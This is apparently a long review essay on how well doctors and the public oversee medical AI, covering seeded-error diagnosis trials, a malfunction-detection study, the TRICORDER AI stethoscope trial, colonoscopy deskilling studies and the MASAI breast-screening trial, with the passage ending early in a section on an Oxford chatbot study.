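A doctor reading an AI system's diagnosis is better placed to oversee it than a driver supervising an automated car at motorway speed. The doctor decides whether to act on the diagnosis, has years of relevant training and usually has minutes to think. If expertise and time were enough to make oversight work, doctors would catch the AI's errors.

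Doctors are also easier to study than Tesla drivers. NHTSA learned about the drivers mainly from their crashes, whereas researchers can plant a mistake (a *seeded error*) in the AI's output and count both the doctors who catch it and those who miss it.

### How a seeded-error experiment works

The researchers assemble cases whose correct answers they know, often vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and test results. Each case comes with advice that the doctor believes an AI system produced, and some of the advice is wrong. The researchers randomly assign doctors either to receive the flawed advice or to be in a control group. If the doctors who receive flawed advice diagnose less accurately than the control group, by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely cause, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

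What the result means depends on the control group. Comparison with doctors who received only correct advice shows how much damage wrong advice does, while comparison with doctors who had no AI shows whether patients would have been better off without the system. People can easily quote the first kind of result as if it were the second.

These experiments also make the AI wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. If a product errs once in 50 cases, a doctor has to read about 150 cases to see three errors, so researchers raise the error rate to save time. The fall in average accuracy therefore does not apply to practice. The chance that a doctor accepts a given wrong answer is a better guide, though still an imperfect one. Doctors who see an error in every second case have more reason to be suspicious than doctors who have not seen one for a month, so the experiments may overstate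 how well doctors catch errors at work. But doctors reading a vignette cannot re-examine the patient or consult a colleague, and a wrong answer harms no one, so they may also do worse than they would at work. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Earlier experiments on scans and X-rays

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced readers did better, but their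 share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one.

By coincidence, the figure of 45.5 per cent also appears in an unrelated MRI study by Wang and others (2023), which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites from a scoping review. In a crossover design, forty clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with the AI. This percentage does not show how many errors they made. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors in 1,000 scans without the AI and 60 with it. If 45.5 per cent of the 60 are due to automation bias, the AI has led clinicians into about 27 errors, yet they still make 40 fewer errors overall. A designer can use the figure to decide what to fix, but a hospital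 cannot use it to decide whether to buy the system.

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI in a study by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues, although they had once looked promising and regulatory guidance had called for them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the study, in which clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly by themselves and 61.7 per cent with a systematically biased AI. When the biased AI also explained its predictions, they reached 63.9 per cent, an improvement that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI system could be biased by patients' demographics, which suggested that training doctors in what AI systems get wrong might also help.

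### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians recruited from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

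Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. The 22 physicians in the control group received unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then marked the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

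The control group scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the group given some flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider for the single most likely diagnosis, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The control group got this diagnosis right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the other group in 76.1 per cent.

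These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the advice in the flawed group was sound. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the doctors who did consult it lost roughly 40 points on each altered case. This estimate is rough because a doctor who spots one error may also start to reject good advice elsewhere.

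Doctors chose whether to consult the AI, so compulsory use cannot explain the result. The trial supports the conclusion that a large problem remained after 20 hours of AI training, but not that the training was useless. Every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better on their own.

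### A traffic light for doubtful answers

The same research group then tried changing what doctors see when they make a decision, and reported the results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

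The intervention combined two cues. A general cue told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For the case-specific cue, three LLMs from different families rated the accuracy of the recommendation, and the physician saw the average as a number and a coloured traffic light. Doctors who received both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or very large. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a listing of the trial updated in March 2026, gives a planned enrolment of 50. Enlarging a trial is harmless if the researchers decide to do so before they look at the results.

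The traffic light probably had a larger effect than the general cue because it pointed to particular answers, but the trial tested the two together, so their effects cannot be separated.

The experiment favoured the traffic light because researchers had added the errors to ChatGPT's answers, and such errors may be fairly easy for three other models to spot. ChatGPT's own errors could be harder to spot, because models that learn from similar text may share the same misconceptions. If the other models shared an error, the doctor would see a green light that wrongly confirmed ChatGPT's answer.

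Half the answers were also wrong, so a red light was usually worth heeding. If errors were rarer, more of the red lights would be false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley link to disuse. If the light turned red for 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, about two red lights in three would be false. The nudge is still the most encouraging result among the seeded-error trials. A trial with ordinary, unplanted errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

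### When a reliable system goes wrong

An AI system in a hospital can also work for months and then fail, perhaps because of faulty inputs or a cyberattack. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this in a single session. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

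Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations. The edited advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also no longer matched the audio, which gave participants a further clue that something was broken.

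Participants classified 81.45 per cent of recordings correctly in the first block and 58.33 per cent in the last, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected its advice 58 per cent of the time and ended up agreeing with it the other 42 per cent.

Their skill had not declined. Half of them had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed level throughout. From the second block onwards, answers given after seeing the AI's advice were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided first answers. Human checking therefore prevented some errors in those blocks, but removing the AI would have prevented more. In the first block, however, the AI was 90 per cent accurate, which was better than the people checking it.

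Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Many must therefore have rejected individual recommendations without concluding that the system had failed. In a hospital, doctors who did this would protect some of their patients but would not report the fault, so the next doctor would start with the same confidence in the system.

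### Why a first opinion did not help

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help their participants too. But in the last block, the group that gave a first opinion got 52.08 per cent right and the group that saw the AI's advice first got 64.58 per cent. Each group had only 24 people, and the groups did not differ overall across the four blocks, so the study is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it does harm.

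The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did.

Given what they had been told, this was a sensible way to react to any single disagreement. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases, the AI really is right in 96 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI will be right in about 19 and only the doctor in about 3. A doctor who believes the stated accuracy should therefore give way about six times out of seven. Cognitive forcing ensures that the doctor forms an opinion, but gives the doctor no reason to prefer it to the AI's.

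The malfunction showed in the number of disagreements. On the same assumptions, doctor and AI should disagree in about 22 cases out of 100 when the AI is working. If the AI is always wrong and the doctor is still right 80 per cent of the time, they will disagree in 80. A person looking at one heart at a time can easily miss this change, but a computer can count disagreements and alert the hospital when the rate jumps. The count requires a record of the doctor's first opinion, so cognitive forcing might be more useful for monitoring the system than for helping the individual doctor. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

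Participants had less information than doctors have in practice. They knew little about the patient beyond age group and sex, and could not examine anyone. The AI's performance also collapsed within 40 cases, faster and more completely than it would in most real failures. That should have made the failure easier to notice, so it is troubling that few participants did. The blocks always came in the same order, and the researchers cannot tell how much the mismatched picture affected the last block.

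### Learning from patients' outcomes

Participants in the heart-sound study were not told which of their answers were right, whereas physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) saw an outcome after every decision. The physicians, recruited online, were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. The analysis of the first experiment included 105 physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to the drug and half hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

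The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians could have discovered this by comparing the groups, but they generally accepted the classification and struggled to learn from the results. They gave the drug less often to patients labelled "low". In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise that either.

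Following the AI's labels made them seem accurate. Suppose a physician treats 25 of the 30 "high" patients and 15 of the 30 "low" ones. On average, 18.5 of the first group and 13.5 of the second will recover, because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who looks only at recoveries will conclude that the AI sorted the patients well. The correct comparison is between treated patients in the two groups, or between treated and untreated patients within each group. To make it, the physician has to keep four tallies and withhold the drug from enough patients.

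Physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, and neither did their views of this system's reliability. A hospital therefore could not have solved the problem by choosing sceptics as overseers.

The physicians had trouble learning from the experiment's feedback, even though it was much faster and clearer than what most doctors get. Outcomes appeared on the screen at once, whereas a doctor in a clinic may never hear what happened to a patient and would rarely see 60 comparable cases in a row. However, the physicians had only a label and an outcome to go on. In a clinic they would also know the patient's history, some of which might contradict the AI.

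### Good advice, and too little use of it

Correct advice does improve diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in Jabbour's experiment, clinicians were over four percentage points more accurate when they saw predictions and explanations from the standard, unbiased AI than when they worked alone. A doctor who refuses all AI advice avoids automation bias but loses this benefit.

Under-use has shown up in trials too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to an ordinary LLM while others used only conventional resources. The LLM alone had a median score of 92 per cent and the physicians without it 74 per cent, yet access to it did not significantly improve physicians' performance. One proposed explanation is that the physicians lacked practice in questioning the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical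 Alignment of Medical AI* suggests another, that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression.

Several of the same researchers then built a system intended to make better use of both the clinician and the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then write a synthesis that listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The clinician could discuss the synthesis with the system before answering. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and 43 gave their own first.

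Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 82 per cent when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional resources. The scores for the two orders did not differ significantly overall, though clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The 75 per cent seems to come from the second group's initial answers, before they saw the AI's. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at a case twice, which a doctor can do without AI.

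In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the clinician consulted the AI and rose in 52. The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. Clinicians were supposed to paste their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers suspect that the AI anchored on them, which would make it a poor check on the clinician's opinion. A developer could prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

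### Explanations, again

Jabbour's disappointing result may not hold for modern LLMs, which can explain themselves in fluent prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some received no AI advice. The rest received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place instead of planting any, and could still see what radiologists did when the advice was wrong.

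Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. The paper attributes the gain largely to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right.

Its figures support that only in part. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6 per cent of the time, so the reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers. It did make them somewhat more likely to accept right ones, and the AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80 per cent compared with 75. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for the AI's correctness. But when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally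 right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect.

Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, accepting its top suggestion 80.0 per cent of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth, even though they are trained to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. However, the AI was wrong on different cases in each format, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those cases were. Designers should still be wary of assuming that more information improves checking.

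### What could account for the difference

Much of the difference between the discouraging and encouraging trials comes from how often the AI was wrong. Everett's system alone scored 87 per cent, so a clinician who copied its every answer would have beaten the average of either collaborative group. In the flawed arm of the first Qazi trial, a doctor who copied the AI would have been wrong in half the cases. A tendency to follow the AI is therefore enough to raise scores in one trial and lower them in the other. The "teammate" result shows that the workflow helps doctors benefit from a good system, but it is weak evidence that the workflow would protect patients from a bad one. The obvious next experiment is to test the workflow with errors planted in the AI's answers.

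What doctors learn from a disagreement may also matter. The heart-sound participants saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal". In the two more successful designs, doctors also received information about the case at hand. Everett's clinicians saw the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which they could compare with the case notes. The traffic light gave no argument, but it warned doctors about a particular answer.

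Whether doctors give their opinion before or after seeing the AI's appears to matter less than many designers have assumed. Giving an opinion first did not protect the heart-sound participants from wrong AI advice, and it gave Everett's clinicians no advantage. A doctor's first opinion is useful if a later step uses it, such as a structured comparison with the AI's opinion or a count of disagreements across many cases.

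There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the AI's assessments. This is reassuring about copying, but the notes would also be similar if doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how doctors would have responded to a serious error.

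The experiments also differ from ordinary work in how much time doctors have. Clinicians in Everett's study spent ten to twelve minutes on each written case, with no patient in the room or waiting outside. Many doctors have about that long for an entire consultation.

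## AI in clinics over time: unused stethoscopes, lost skill and a redesigned screening process

The experiments with planted errors were short, and the researchers gave the doctors the AI to use, so they cannot show whether doctors would still use a product a year later or how using it would change the way they work. Field studies can show both, and substantial ones now exist from general practice, colonoscopy and breast screening.

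### An AI stethoscope in general practice

Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over, in which an AI stethoscope detected 12 of 13 cases of significant valve disease and a traditional one detected 6. The AI stethoscope also raised more false alarms. Trained study coordinators operated it, so the study could not show whether or how busy general practitioners (GPs) would use it.

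*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 205 British general practices. In the trial, 96 practices received AI stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 carried on as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then each give a yes or no for one condition: a weakly pumping heart (the most common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes) or valve disease.

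Assigning whole practices instead of individual patients is called cluster randomisation. It suits a device that sits in the consulting room, because what a GP learns from using it with one patient carries over to the next. GPs in the trial decided when to use the device, so the result includes doctors who left it unused and measures the benefit a health service would get from buying it.

The primary endpoint was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the records of all registered patients, whether or not a doctor had examined them with the device. The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses made in the community with the number made through hospital admissions. This matters because more than 70 per cent of British patients with heart failure are diagnosed only after an emergency admission, according to the British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial.

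After 12 months, the practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). There was no detectable gain, and the interval makes a gain of more than about 2 per cent unlikely. Diagnosis did not shift from hospitals to the community either.

### Why the comparison among users is weaker

In August 2025, after the same trial had finished, the BBC and the Guardian had reported it as a success, based on a conference presentation that used a different analysis. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains that the presentation compared patients whom doctors had examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices. In this "per-protocol" analysis, the examined patients were more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (2.33 times as likely),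 atrial fibrillation (3.45 times) and valve disease (1.92 times).

Randomisation made the two groups of practices alike, but examined patients still differed from unexamined ones because GPs use a stethoscope when something about the patient suggests a heart problem. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching patients on their records, but a record may not mention that someone looked grey and struggled with the stairs. The control patients had seen a doctor face to face at least once, but had not necessarily been examined with any kind of stethoscope. The researchers could link the necessary data to only about half of the examined patients.

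Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's post, noted that the examined patients were older and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease. He also objected to counting diagnoses at all, because even a device that flagged people at random would lead to more diagnoses by sending more people for tests. Two-thirds of the patients the AI flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

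A rough calculation also gives reason to doubt the figure of 2.33. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8 per cent of the patients registered with the practices that had the device. Doctors mostly examined people with symptoms, so this group might ordinarily account for, say, 5 per cent of new heart failure cases. If the device had multiplied diagnoses in the group by 2.33, total diagnoses in those practices would have risen by almost 7 per cent, which the randomised comparison makes unlikely. The device may well have helped some patients, but part of the apparent benefit probably reflects whom the doctors chose to examine.

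### Why practices stopped using it

The British Heart Foundation reports that 70 per cent of the practices with the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. Pillay writes in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40 per cent had stopped using it altogether by month 12. Five practices made 34 per cent of all the recordings, and one of them made almost a fifth.

Heavy use by some practices can keep the average high while others stop using a product. The trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) set a warning level of fewer than five recordings a month per practice, averaged across all practices. Over the year the average was about eleven. A manufacturer tracking total recordings could have concluded that the product was doing well while most of its customers were losing interest.

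The doctors gave practical reasons. Each clinician had to install an app on their own smartphone, pair it with the stethoscope and have a working internet connection. According to Pillay, clinicians sometimes struggled to capture a clean signal, and they had to copy the results into the patient's record by hand. They ranked integration with the record system above financial incentives when asked what would most improve uptake. The recording takes 15 seconds, but the GP also has to fit the other steps into a short consultation.

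False alarms may have contributed to this disuse, but ordinary inconvenience seems to explain more of it. Clinicians also rarely saw a benefit from putting up with the inconvenience. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart failure cases in the practices with the device. With 972 users, that is fewer than one and a half cases per clinician in the year. A GP could use the stethoscope conscientiously for months without it detecting anything.

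Medcalf, drawing on The Lancet's press materials, attributes the disappointing result mainly to this inconsistent use and says that the device itself performed well. The second claim is less certain than the first, because Klinglmueller read the trial's figures as showing that the AI detected only 20 to 40 per cent of cases. However, he could not find how the researchers had established who was ill. If he is right, better integration would help less than its advocates expect, and a GP would be unwise to rely on a negative result to rule out disease.

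There is still good reason to think integration matters. An American trial put AI into electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pillay describes how the AI's result appeared in the ECG report and triggered an alert in the patient's record recommending a heart scan, so doctors had nothing extra to operate, and uptake was nearly complete. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that, across 120 primary care teams, doctors with the AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1 per cent of patients, compared with 1.6 per cent under usual care. The two trials differ in country, patients and algorithm, so integration may not explain the whole contrast.

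### Did AI make colonoscopists worse?

If AI takes over part of their work, doctors could lose the skills they stop using, as Bainbridge described happening to plant operators. This loss, called deskilling, would leave doctors less able to find what the AI misses.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks anything suspicious on the live video. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. When doctors have higher rates, fewer of their patients later develop bowel cancer.

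In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* that this rate had dropped after four Polish centres introduced AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes the design. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared only the unassisted colonoscopies, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after.

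The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per procedure did not change, but there were too few of them for this to be very reassuring.

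If AI caused the drop, these doctors may have picked up a habit of waiting for the software to mark something, rather than lost skill. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the introduction, so they were not short of practice. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when the software was on. Such a habit could carry over to days when the software is off, and doctors could perhaps unlearn it quickly. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that doctors had trained with books and mentors, and that with an AI suggesting where to look, "we don't know how to behave".

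### The objections, and two later studies

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If these figures reflect the centres' whole workload, the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, could have been used to test this explanation, but Zhou notes that the study did not report them.

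The patients also differed, with women making up 62 per cent before AI was introduced and 55 per cent afterwards. This difference doesn't support the critics' argument, because men are more likely to have adenomas, so a larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou thinks other differences probably remain after adjustment, and finds it unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected at random.

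The AI-assisted procedures, which the researchers excluded from their comparison, give another reason for doubt. The Hospitalist gives the detection rate with AI as 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent that the same centres had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the rate. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which it was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A heavier workload or healthier patients would have lowered both of the later Polish rates, whereas a loss of unassisted skill most directly explains only the fall in the rate without AI. However, the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent is small enough to be chance, and a habit of searching less could also make doctors detect less while using AI.

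The same figures show how a study can overstate a product's benefit. Someone who looked only at the months after AI was introduced would have credited it with a gain of 2.9 points, from 22.4 to 25.3. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have done this, by comparing AI with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

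*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, and later colonoscopy studies have not reproduced the original finding. The most informative of these is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which tracks the adenoma rate and does not require laboratory examination of the tissue.

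| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, once they had adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' 36.3 per cent was higher than at the start, but their later patients were older and more of them had symptoms.

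The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to affect them much. A study by Okumura and colleagues was also encouraging, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, calls the result "a reassuring signal".

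*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in Veterans Health Administration facilities found that AI raised detection at every level of skill. That result applies to doctors working with the software on. In a hospital where it is nearly always on, a small drop in detection when it is off may be acceptable, provided that somebody measures it. A hospital could do so fairly cheaply by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days and recording detection rates and withdrawal times.

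### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists. The radiologists saw the AI's opinion beside each image and were relied on to reject it when it was wrong, which is the most obvious way to add AI to screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The trial involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For about half of them, a commercial AI system scored the cancer risk of each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The other women had the standard two readings.

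Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. The workload would have fallen by 50 per cent if every woman's scan had been read once instead of twice, so few women can have needed a second reader. False alarms were no more common with AI, as epocrates reports that 98.5 per cent of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

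The final results concentrate on interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that women are better off. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than the standard method, although headlines presented the difference as a proven reduction. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the numbers in the two groups as comparable. AusDoc also reports that the interval cancers included 21 per cent fewer large tumours and 27 per cent fewer of the types other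 than "luminal A", which is generally the least aggressive. These figures are encouraging but rest on fewer cases.

Most of the extra cancers found by AI-supported screening would not otherwise have surfaced within two years. In the control group, screening caught 73.8 per cent of cancers, so out of every 100, about 74 were found at screening and 26 in the interval. By the trial's percentages, AI-supported screening of the same women would have found about 95, and about 23 would have appeared in the interval, which is 21 more at screening and only 3 fewer afterwards. The extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. Finding them early may have spared some women much harsher treatment later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Longer follow-up will be needed to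 tell these cases apart.

### Why dividing the work may succeed

If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the woman has one reader instead of two. Suppose that each radiologist misses 20 cancers in 100, independently of the other, and that the AI gives 85 of the 100 a score of 10. Two readers for everyone would miss 4 cancers. With two readers for scores of 10 and one for the rest, the radiologists would miss about 3 of the 85 and 3 of the other 15, or 6 in all. If the AI cleared all the lower scores by itself, the total would be about 18, so the single human reading makes up for most of the AI's mistakes.

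The radiologists who provide this protection still look for cancer in an image and do not have to work out whether a machine has malfunctioned. The second readings go to the women most likely to have cancer, so second readers spend less time looking at healthy tissue, which should make it easier to stay alert.

Disuse is also less of a risk. The score assigns the readers before anyone opens the image, so doctors don't have to remember to use the AI. The screening process also gives radiologists less work, whereas the AI stethoscope gave GPs more.

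But the division of work cannot explain the whole result, because reducing the number of readings does not by itself find more cancers. Radiologists in MASAI could also see the AI's score, and its marks on the most suspicious images, while they read. This advice probably accounts for much of the extra detection. It also left room for automation bias, because a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully. The trial compared the whole package with standard screening, so it did not measure how much each part contributed. It does show that any harm from false reassurance did not cancel the benefits.

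### What MASAI leaves untested

The result comes from one AI product in the Swedish screening programme. A programme in which only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save, and would have to pay for any second readings it added.

The AI also worked properly throughout, as far as the published results show. If an update or a new type of X-ray machine caused it to score cancers too low, many women would lose their second reader, and the remaining radiologist would see a reassuringly low score beside the image. Individual radiologists would probably not notice, just as few participants in the heart-sound experiment realised that their system had failed. The programme could watch for a sudden change in the share of scores of 10, which would reveal a large failure within days. A subtler failure might show only in the interval cancers, up to two years later.

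The results also do not show how radiologists will read after ten years of this arrangement, or how well newcomers will learn if they have never read without seeing a score. The colonoscopy studies leave both questions open.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores. The trial therefore provides no evidence for letting the AI clear low-risk scans by itself, although people running a screening programme that is short of radiologists may see this as the natural next step.

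## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

In a clinic, a doctor examines the patient, consults the AI and decides what to do with its answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache at home has to choose which symptoms to type and judge the reply alone, usually without the medical knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. Having a human in the loop protects less here than elsewhere, because doing nothing about a serious illness can be the most dangerous outcome. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

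### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do in this position. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups that reflected the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. The scenarios mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. In one that VentureBeat describes, an engineering student finds it painful to look down, but he also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams.

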